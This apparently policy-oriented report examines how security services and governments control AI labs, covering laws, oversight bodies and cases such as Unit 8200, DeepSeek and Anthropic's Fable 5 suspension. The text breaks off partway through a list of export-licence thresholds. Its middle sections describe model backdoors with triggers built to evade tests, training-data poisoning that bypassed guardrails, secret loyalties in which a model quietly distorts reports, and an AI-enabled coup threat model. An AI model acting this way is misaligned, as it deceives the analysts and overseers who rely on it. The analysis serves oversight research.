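# Oversight and Transparency of AI Labs Controlled by State Security Services

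## What it means for a security service to control an AI lab

Private companies build most of the world's advanced AI models. Governments build a few, and they hold several kinds of power over the companies that build the rest. Sometimes a security service builds the model or holds that power. A security service here means a state body for intelligence, internal security or signals interception, as distinct from a trade ministry, an internet regulator or the armed forces at large. When one is involved, outsiders have trouble learning who decides what goes into a model, whether it is safe to release and what the public hears about it. Overseeing such labs largely means piecing those decisions together from laws, company disclosures, leaks, inspections and technical tests.

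The degree of control varies widely, as two cases show. In Israel, Unit 8200, a cyber and surveillance unit within the army's Military Intelligence Directorate, has been building its own large language model. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the training data ran to some 100 billion words of Arabic, which the army gathered partly by intercepting Palestinians' conversations. DeepSeek, by contrast, is a private Chinese company controlled by its founder, but some top AI staff there and at other private firms need official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting from May 2026 in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By the autumn, officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to Bloomberg's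 follow-up in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

Control, in the strict sense, is the power to decide what a lab trains, releases or conceals. Unit 8200 clearly has that power over its own model, but it is less clear who has it over DeepSeek. The travel rule gives the state leverage over people who build models, but it doesn't show whether any official has ever decided what DeepSeek trains or releases.

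### Five degrees of state power

A state-linked lab is an AI developer that a state runs, partly owns, informally directs, or can legally compel. A lab that only sells to a state is not state-linked, although people often talk as if it were. Each of these relationships leaves different kinds of evidence.

**An agency runs the lab.** Unit 8200 is the example. The evidence to look for is about the chain of command: who employs the researchers, whose machines hold the model, and who approves its use. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the unit's AI project to +972 Magazine and its partners, and an intelligence officer who presented himself as its lead had already described it in a conference lecture in Tel Aviv. The co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli language-model company, also confirmed that some of his employees had worked on it during reserve duty. Open statements from named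 participants are about the best public evidence available on this subject, but the investigation could not establish whether the army had used the model.

**The state owns part of it.** When DeepSeek first took outside money, in June 2026, most investors had to pay into a partnership that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages, and they got no votes. But China's state-backed AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* put the fund's investment at around $150 million, in a company that investors valued at more than $50 billion. That would buy only roughly 0.3 percent, and Liang kept control.

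Company registries are the natural place to check who owns a lab. After DeepSeek's second round, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) used registration records to identify the telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the new investors. But *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reported that these investors have no votes. Showing control through ownership would require evidence about votes, board seats and vetoes. A tiny holding with a veto could matter more than a large one without votes, and the shareholder agreements that would show who holds these rights usually stay private.

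**The law can compel a lab.** On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of its most powerful model. The company disabled both models for every customer and wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Fable 5 came back about two weeks later, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Both a legal text that grants the power and a record of someone using it count as evidence for this degree of control, but the text alone only establishes what a state could do. The Fable 5 order is evidence of a power to halt a release, which is a weaker power than making a lab train something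 or hide it.

**Officials direct it informally.** The Straits Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not ban them from going. In such a case, there may be no written order. The United States may be developing something similar. According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to new models, whether or not any rule requires it. The best evidence of informal direction would be messages, minutes or testimony from the people who received the instruction. A sudden change of behaviour after a meeting with officials is weaker evidence, since labs often change course for commercial reasons.

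**The state is only a customer.** OpenAI refused Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model, and the Israeli army later bought use of it through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Evidence of this kind of relationship includes contracts, procurement notices and any sign that the seller can refuse. Anthropic did refuse, insisting on safeguards against the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon deemed the company a supply chain risk, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Few ordinary buyers can do that to a supplier, so buying from a lab and directing it are hard to distinguish in practice.

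A lab can have several of these relationships at once, and the order above ranks them only roughly by strength. For example, an informal request that everybody obeys probably matters more than a 0.3 percent stake.

### Control, regulation, funding and procurement

Regulation sets conditions for a whole class of firms and lets each firm choose how to operate within them. In October 2026, for instance, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax received clearance under China's AI export controls to offer their models overseas, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV and cited by Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. A company that needs permission to sell abroad can still decide what to build. Funding gives a lab money and perhaps gives the funder influence, while procurement pays for a finished product. Any of the three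 can become control once the lab is no longer in a position to refuse.

One way to tell whether a state controls a lab is to find a case where the two wanted different things and see who prevailed. The Fable 5 dispute is an unusually clear example. Anthropic argued publicly that the reported weakness was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things, but it complied. So the government controlled a release for about two weeks through a regulatory tool. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic's main objection was that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a model already deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also objected to the procedure, since it supports a government power to block unsafe releases only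 if a transparent process set out in statute governs it.

The test is inconclusive when a lab has never openly disagreed with its government, because the lab may be under control or may simply want the same things.

Control can also be partial. The Cairo Review essay separates custody of a model, authority over its release, control over who has access, and the final say. A state can hold one of these without the others. Washington, for example, exercised control over Fable 5 without ever taking possession of its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.

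### Which arm of the state is acting

Most of the state bodies in these examples are not security services. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the Fable 5 directive. The state shareholder in DeepSeek is an investment fund. Bloomberg's sources on the Chinese travel rules mentioned only "government agencies", and its reporters sought comment from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

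A security service may still be behind a ministry's decision. The Cairo Review essay says the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-interception service, probably had a part in the Fable 5 episode, but it infers this from the kind of concern involved. The essay also describes Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA to assist with cyber operations against China. That relationship is closer than any the reports above document for DeepSeek, but it is one between a supplier and a customer, and it doesn't establish that the NSA decides what Anthropic releases.

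The claim that a security service controls a lab needs evidence that some part of the state makes the lab's decisions, and separate evidence that this part is the security service. Public evidence tends to support only the first, if it supports either.

### What outsiders can test without permission

Some questions about a lab can be put to its models directly. How far this goes depends on how the lab releases them.

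A developer that publishes open weights puts a model's trained parameters online, so anyone with enough computing power can run it independently. DeepSeek did this with its V4 model in April 2026. A developer that offers only an API keeps the model on its own servers and returns answers over the internet. In a black-box audit, auditors test a model only through its inputs and outputs. In a white-box audit, they also use its weights and the internal activity those weights produce as the model runs.

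| How the lab releases the model | Who can do a black-box audit | Who can do a white-box audit |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (DeepSeek V4) | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone with enough computing power and the expertise |
| API only (Fable 5) | Anyone with an account, while access lasts | Only people the lab admits, unless a state forces access or someone steals the weights |
| No outside access (Unit 8200's model) | Only people the agency admits | Only people the agency admits |

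The agency-run model is secret partly by design, since intelligence work calls for a system with no connection to other networks. API access is also unreliable for independent testing. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all customers, any independent tester who relied on a customer account lost access too. A developer can also see the queries sent through an API, and could in principle recognise an auditor and serve a different model.

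Open weights remove these problems but leave others. Auditors can examine the copy the lab chose to publish, but it may differ from the version in the lab's own app. The weights also come without a record of the training data or of who approved the release.

### Three kinds of hidden influence

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three ways in which someone could make a model serve an outside interest.

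The simplest kind is systematic political bias. For example, a model trained to favour the Chinese Communist Party would do so whoever is asking. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying kind, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. Its cause is harder to identify, since the bias might come from an official's instruction, a content law that binds every company, or just slanted training text.

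A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a fixed trigger switches on. A coding model might write sound software until a particular variable name appears, and then insert a security flaw. An attacker can require two triggers, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of one target company, so that the behaviour never appears in the developer's tests. Planting backdoors is already feasible. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne also cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

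A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body, called the principal. It doesn't have to depend on a specific trigger. For example, a model that helps government analysts could work out for itself, case by case, which small distortion would help a foreign intelligence service. It might underestimate troop numbers in one report and leave a name out of another. An auditor would have no trigger phrase to search for and no consistent bias to measure. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme in this way, but might soon gain them. Models have improved quickly since then, so that judgement may already be out of date.

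Banerjee and Aarne's analysis mostly assumes an honest developer under attack from outside or from a rogue insider. If the lab itself answers to a security service, the service can ask for the behaviour it wants, without having to smuggle poisoned documents past the lab's filters. Two of the four defences they propose, secure infrastructure and audits of training data, then lose much of their value to outsiders because the lab operates them. Outsiders can attempt the other two, testing the finished model and monitoring its behaviour in use, within the limits of their access.

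### Why such a lab is harder to audit than an ordinary firm

An ordinary company that hides a defect faces checks from courts, regulators and its own employees. When a security service is involved, some of those checks are part of the same state as the organization under suspicion.

A security service can classify information about a lab it controls. When asked about Unit 8200's model, the Israeli army's spokesperson declined to address specific questions "due to the sensitive nature of the information". Silence is evidence of control only to the extent that a controlled lab is more likely to stay silent than an independent one. If both would probably do so, silence should barely change anyone's mind. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about travel approval, as one would expect whether or not a service controlled them.

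The state can also punish the informant. In the United States and Israel, insiders who reveal classified work risk prosecution. In China, rules in force since 15 September 2026 govern exit bans, including in cases of potential violations of industrial and technological security. The Financial Times reported that authorities had already barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta. None of these measures is known to have targeted anyone for talking to an auditor. An engineer with a family in Hangzhou might still hesitate to do so, and Bloomberg's sources on the travel rules all asked for anonymity.

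The obvious auditor of an AI lab may be the party suspected of interfering with it. Security services have the people and the clearances to inspect a lab properly, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend that teams from the US intelligence community test the security of AI companies' infrastructure, and that private firms try to poison the models. This makes good sense against a Chinese or Russian attacker. But if an American agency is suspected, the exercise would let it run part of the investigation into itself and learn where the lab's defences are weak.

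## Laws that let security services direct a lab, and the bodies that can check them

Laws are the easiest evidence to find of a state's power over its AI labs, because governments publish most of them. But a statute can't show whether a security service has used the powers in it, and some of the statutes below prohibit labs from disclosing the orders they receive.

### What Chinese law demands of a lab

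The most frequently cited provisions are in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they learn of it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies (the state security organs, the intelligence arm of the police, and military intelligence) require that help. Their officers can enter restricted premises, question people, take files, and requisition communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

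Two other laws deal specifically with data. Under Article 35 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), organizations must cooperate when the police or state security need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lets state security officers examine a company's electronic equipment and programs, and obtain its documents and data. These steps need approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above, but not from a judge. In an espionage inquiry, the people and organizations concerned must give truthful information and "may not refuse".

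An AI lab's training data, user logs and unreleased weights would all seem to fall within these powers.

### Whether a lab could refuse

Most of the dispute over Article 7 is about whether the law can require a lab to build something, such as a model with a backdoor, which is a much bigger demand than handing over data it already holds. The dispute began well before today's AI labs, with the telecoms manufacturer Huawei.

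The case for a broad reading starts with what the law leaves out. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner 2017) points out that the law gives no one a right to refuse. It doesn't define "intelligence", and it ties intelligence work to a concept of national security so broad that almost any economic or technological matter fits. It also doesn't distinguish obstructing an officer, which carries a penalty, from simply failing to help. Separate counter-espionage rules, quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, treat a refusal by someone with a legal duty to assist as intentional obstruction. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026) applies the broad reading to the transfer of commercial AI to the military, and concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to turn the party down. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*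 goes further and argues that the law only codified common practice, in which case its exact wording hardly matters.

Huawei's lawyers, the firm Zhong Lun, argued for a narrow reading of the law, telling the Financial Times that it does not compel "malicious activities" and that these would breach the privacy protections in China's constitution. They also noted that no law explicitly mentions installing a backdoor. The text gives them some support. Article 7 requires help only "in accordance with the law", Article 8 requires the agencies to respect people's rights, and Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers. According to Tanner, legislators also struck "enterprises" from the draft list of who must assist, although "organizations" remained and easily covers a company. Oxford Law Blogs' *The National Security Risks Over Huawei and its 5G Network* (2019) also expresses doubt that the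 law could, in theory, reach Huawei's business abroad.

Other lawyers weren't persuaded. Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, told the Financial Times that the point about backdoors was "disingenuous" because it did not address how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Wang Congwei of the Beijing Jingshi law firm said Huawei could not refuse.

The broad reading is clearly stronger for data stored in China. The duty there hardly depends on Article 7, because the data and counter-espionage laws impose it more plainly. The text better supports the narrow reading when the demand is to build a backdoor or train in a secret loyalty, though it is hard to see where a lab could use that reading. Article 27 gives everyone the right to report abuses by the agencies, but, as Tanner noted, the law provides no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it.

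A lab would probably comply with a data request more out of worry about what officials could do to its staff and permits than to avoid a fine. Under the Data Security Law, the fine for refusing a request is at most 500,000 yuan (roughly 70,000 US dollars), which is trivial for a company as valuable as DeepSeek.

### How the same laws keep foreign auditors out

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The maximum fine is 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing China's own security services, so a lab that received conflicting demands would readily refuse the foreign one.

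Article 36 wouldn't clearly stop a private auditor or a foreign AI safety institute, since neither is a court or a police force, but other provisions might. The Data Security Law restricts exports of "important data", with fines of up to 10 million yuan. The Counterespionage Law defines espionage to include illegally giving a foreign organization any document or data "related to national security or interests". The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned in a notice on these laws that this definition exposes ordinary business activity to legal risk. An engineer who sent test logs to an auditor in London might not know in advance whether the logs fell under it. The NCSC also warned that the laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist Chinese intelligence, a risk that an auditing firm with local staff would share.

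China's secrecy law also makes oversight harder. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret. The full Chinese text, in a comparison chart by NPC Observer (2024), bans taking secret material out of the country without approval and sets official procedures for showing it to foreign organizations or foreign employees. Staff who handle secrets need approval to travel abroad, and they face limits on travel and new jobs for a period after they leave. Article 36 also covers data that becomes secret only when someone combines it. This complicates audits, which consist largely of combining records of who ordered a training run, on which machines and with what data.

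Lawyers disagree about how far the 2024 revision of China's State Secrets Law reaches ordinary companies. The revision extends protection to "work secrets", meaning sensitive official information that falls short of a state secret. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* interprets this as a rule mainly for government bodies. *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, is more cautious and advises multinationals to keep internal investigations of their Chinese activities inside China as much as possible. An auditor who followed that advice would leave the evidence within the security services' reach and take only a summary out of the country.

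None of these laws bans foreign audits outright. An audit could be legal with approval, but the approval would have to come from the state whose influence the auditor wanted to investigate. Auditors who download open weights and test them outside China avoid nearly all of these restrictions.

### What the US did about DeepSeek on the strength of Chinese law

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the Secretary signed the order under a 2018 supply-chain law on 24 July and it took effect that day, almost three months before it was made public.

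DHS described DeepSeek as privately owned, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The department's concern was that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the legal system gives the government "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure, so anything a US official typed into the app could reach the Chinese state and become useful intelligence. That concern does not depend on state ownership. The reported grounds include no case of DeepSeek giving user data to a Chinese agency, or of an agency asking for it.

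This argument applies only when the model runs on DeepSeek's own servers. If a US agency downloads the open weights and runs them on an isolated machine, its prompts never go to China. Yet the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. For those, DHS argued that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", as The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reported. It also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, but flaws in an app are weak evidence about a model's weights.

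The ban may still be sensible, because a buyer with other suppliers can reject a product over a risk without proof that anyone has exploited it. But accusing a Chinese security service of using DeepSeek's data, or of deciding what DeepSeek trains, would require evidence that it had done so.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied the next day that China opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and the politicisation of technology and trade, according to The Straits Times' *China opposes ban on use of DeepSeek by US government agencies*. Her reported remarks did not address the claim about Chinese law. A denial from DeepSeek wouldn't have settled much either, since Article 7 would require the company to keep an intelligence request secret, and a company that never received one has no good way to prove it. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *How China's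 Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), argues that Article 7 has led other countries to scrutinise all Chinese companies.

### American powers, and briefly Russian ones

Another government could use the same reasoning against American models. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN made a similar point in *U.S. shall stop accusing China's National Intelligence Law*, where the lawyer Edward Lehman called American complaints "hypocritical" given what Edward Snowden had revealed about US surveillance. The comparison is fair for data, but less fair for the ways a company can challenge a demand.

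National Security Letters let the FBI demand subscriber and billing records from a communications company without a judge's approval, and usually forbid the company to mention the demand. Demands for the content of messages fall under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a special court that sits in secret. Companies can challenge both kinds of demand in court, and Tanner contrasts the many American lawsuits over National Security Letters with the lack of any procedure for such challenges in China's Intelligence Law. But a challenge may also be kept secret. Yahoo challenged an order for its users' data in 2007 and lost in 2008, and the government did not allow it to be named as the challenger until 2013. All these powers concern information about users, and they don't clearly authorize an agency to make a lab change how a model behaves.

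The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to that. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets officials demand information about an industry. The Biden administration used this information power in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review recounts. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement in January 2025.

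Nobody has tested in court whether the Act could force a lab to train a new model or strip the safeguards from an existing one. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, so a lab might argue that it has no unsafeguarded model to sell. The government might answer that it was ordering a service the lab performs every day. Under either argument, the power belongs to the president and the departments he delegates it to, so a security service would have to work through them.

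The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, applies to labs through their contracts. It instructs the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring made this "pattern of conduct" clause one of its main warnings to contractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, which they must report to two of the president's advisers.

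A lab can still decline to sell on these terms, so in that sense the memorandum is about procurement and doesn't amount to control. But a lab that does sell loses a protection it might want to keep, the ability to switch off a model that the customer is misusing.

The memorandum also brings security services further into the labs by telling the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These can include joint attack exercises, better data centre security and help with vetting staff. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) welcomes the vetting because it could help labs keep foreign researchers on sensitive work. That hope is reasonable, but vetting would also give intelligence agencies some influence over who builds the most advanced models, and a lab that feared losing its foreign staff might find the offer hard to decline.

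In Russia, telecoms operators must install equipment that gives the Federal Security Service (FSB) direct access to their traffic, under a system called SORM. The FSB needs a court order to intercept messages but doesn't have to show it to the operator, which the European Court of Human Rights criticised in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Since 2016, internet companies on a state register have also had to give the FSB the means to decrypt messages. Yandex, which builds language models, has had services on that register for years. The law on the FSB also lets it place officers in companies if the management consents. These rules make FSB access to user data plausible, but they show little about who decides what Yandex trains.

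### Who can inspect secret AI work in the United States

When the work is classified, oversight depends on people who have clearance to see it and some independence from the agency doing it.

Inspectors general are probably the best placed to check how security services direct a lab. Most large US agencies have one, and another covers the intelligence community. They can read classified files, interview officials and subpoena documents from contractors, which could include a lab's records of its work for the NSA. The Director of National Intelligence can stop an investigation by the community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must give Congress the reasons within seven days. Inspectors general's lack of job security is a larger weakness. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled that September that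 the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors.

The House and Senate intelligence committees have a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they help set the agencies' budgets. For covert action, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders. The committees depend heavily on what the agencies choose to show them. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that CIA officers had improperly searched the computer system Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's detention programme. Republicans have chaired both committees since January 2025, so members of the president's party have decided what the committees investigate.

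Courts can issue binding orders, but only if somebody brings a case. Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk led to litigation. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, the company negotiated instead of suing, according to a legal analysis by Mondaq (2026). Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, went to court over the restriction. If an order is secret, there may be no outside party to challenge it, because nobody outside the lab knows about it. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence or dismiss a case to protect state secrets.

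The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified records. Its reports have influenced surveillance law. But it could review a secret AI project only if the project served counterterrorism. In January 2025, Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum.

Memorandum 11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties when they use AI. It does not mention inspectors general, Congress or the privacy board, so it gives them no new duties. They keep their existing powers, which come from statutes that a memorandum can't repeal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

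### British and Chinese counterparts

In Britain the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees a team that approves the most intrusive surveillance warrants and inspects the agencies that use them. The commissioner also has a panel of technical advisers, whose expertise would help with AI. Inspectors check the agencies' large sets of personal data, so they could see some of a secret model's training data. A separate tribunal hears complaints, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the agencies' policy and spending. Ministers can withhold sensitive material from the committee, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. The committee has complained publicly that its staff and resources are controlled by the Cabinet Office, which is part of the government it scrutinises.

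One British power shows how these bodies might matter to an AI lab. A minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain a way to provide data to the authorities, and the company may not reveal the notice. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one over its encrypted cloud storage. A judicial commissioner must approve such notices in advance, which provides a check, but the public learned of this one from a leak. The tribunal later refused the government's request to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret.

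China also has formal checks. Chapter IV of the Counterespionage Law requires internal supervision of state security officers and lets anyone report an abuse to a higher state security office, the prosecutors or the state's supervisory organ. Whichever body receives the report must investigate and reply. A company can ask for a review of a penalty within 60 days and then sue. It isn't clear that it could sue over a demand for help, as opposed to a penalty for refusing.

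The Communist Party sits above all of these bodies. The Counterespionage Law places counterespionage work under the "centralized and unified leadership" of the party's Central Committee, and a Canadian government publication, *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, notes that the Intelligence Law makes support for party rule one of the agencies' legal purposes. The party can punish a security official who uses a lab for private gain, and the punishment can be severe. Ma Jian, a former vice-minister of state security, received a life sentence in 2018 for bribery and other crimes. But these checks would not protect against an order that the party leadership wanted.

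### What AI rules leave out

General AI rules usually don't cover secret work. The Trump administration's main guidance on federal use of AI, memorandum M-25-21, excludes national security systems. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they would not cover a model that a security service kept for itself.

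Secret systems may have their own rules, but outsiders have trouble checking what they are. Memorandum 11 ordered a new policy for AI in US national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex. It also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy, and its associated guidance, which included a public list of prohibited uses. The DHS ban on DeepSeek does not cover national security systems. A separate statute bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems, with exceptions for national security and research, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

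Some of these exemptions are reasonable, since a public register of intelligence models would help foreign spies. But the exemptions depend on inspectors with security clearances to provide the oversight that public rules provide elsewhere, and several of those inspectors have lost their jobs.

### The argument that secret control of AI could let a few people seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), give perhaps the most serious reason to care about this gap. They argue that a very small group with control of advanced AI could take over a country, including an established democracy. The argument runs roughly like this:

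1. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and enough of them can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do much of what those people do.
3. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to them, openly or in secret.
4. A small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.
5. So the group could seize power without the people who might have stopped it.

A recent case in South Korea supports the claim about cooperation. The president declared martial law in December 2024, but the attempt failed within hours, partly because many soldiers were reluctant to use force against legislators and protesters.

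The premise that AI could replace those soldiers is the easiest to doubt, because armies, police forces and power stations still run on human labour, and a plotter would need to automate much of it before anyone objected. But AI might still reduce the number of people a coup needs, since it could help with surveillance, planning and cyber attacks long before it could control the streets. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades.

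A military AI that obeys its chain of command will obey whoever is at the top, so its loyalty to that person doesn't have to be hidden. Memorandum 11 requires AI systems to be "steerable" and to operate lawfully, but it doesn't specify whether a system should refuse an unlawful order, as a soldier should. A secret loyalty would be harder to build because it has to go undetected in testing. But a lab's leaders could have access to both the training process and the tests, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

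Exclusive access looks doubtful while several developers have similarly capable models. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, and says that one of them, Zhipu, scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests in early 2026. But a lab's published models may not show what it has internally. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos only to the US government and a few dozen trusted companies. Davidson and his colleagues also expect that AI could speed up AI research, which might turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. A government could also concentrate AI capabilities by ordering the leading labs to merge into one project.

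Under the proposed checks, labs would train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the lab's own executives. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties. Several bodies would have access to the strongest systems and know what they can do, and governments would buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. One objection is that wider access makes theft and misuse more likely. The proposed response is to share access among institutions that can check each other, rather than publish everything. A harder problem is that government oversight of labs gives more knowledge and influence to officials, who could themselves be plotting to seize power. Splitting the oversight among the executive, the legislature and the courts reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

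Memorandum 11 is consistent with some of these proposals and works against others. It favours using multiple vendors, and its ban on unapproved modifications would make it harder for a lab's executives to add a hidden loyalty to a military system after delivery. The same passage also stops a company from shutting off a system that officials are using unlawfully. If the threat comes from inside the government, the company's refusal would have been one of the few checks that didn't depend on the official giving the orders.

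## How governments take part in safety and release decisions

Outsiders need recorded decisions to learn what officials have demanded of a lab and how the lab responded, because laws set out only what officials may demand. China and the United States each have a handful of recorded decisions, most of them from 2026. The American cases are better documented because companies, officials and judges often gave competing accounts of the same event.

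### China's tests of public chatbots

The most routine form of state involvement in China is the filing a company makes before offering a chatbot to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs the filing system, is an internet regulator and also an office of the Communist Party's Central Committee, but it is not a security service.

On paper, China's requirement is light. Article 17 of its 2023 rules on generative AI requires providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. It builds on 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after a service went live.

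Practice is stricter. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the procedure together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. It goes roughly like this:

1. The company files its algorithm in the older registry, which is largely a formality.
2. If the product is open to the public, the authorities ask for a second, harder filing for large models. Lawyers have a name for this filing, but the regulator doesn't use it.
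3. The company hands over records of its own tests and creates accounts through which the provincial cyberspace office can test the model before launch.
4. If the testers dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they try again, sometimes for several rounds.
5. The provincial office publishes the filing once the CAC is satisfied.

Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the tests, but they didn't say to whom. There is no official account of what the testers ask. The insiders all expected political content to come first, which fits the legal requirement that chatbots express "core socialist values".

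Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether this amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, and don't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. On Sheehan's account the CAC can stop a launch, while on Zhang's it mostly keeps a list.

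Sheehan's description seems more accurate for public chatbots, since keeping a list would not normally require repeated testing before launch. Zhang's description fits the older filing well. But the interviews are more than two years old, the lawyers sometimes contradicted each other, and the procedure was still changing at the time.

In Sheehan's reading, the CAC has real but narrow control. It can delay a release and, by demanding more fine-tuning, influence how a lab trains the public version of a model. The CAC could in principle use the same procedure to test for hacking skills or knowledge of biological weapons, though nothing in the lawyers' accounts suggests that it did so in 2024. The procedure doesn't apply to models that a lab uses only internally.

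### The October 2026 export proposal

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. According to ChinaTalk (2026), 14 of the 40 would face an outright ban and 26 would need a licence. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model met any one of these conditions:

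- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

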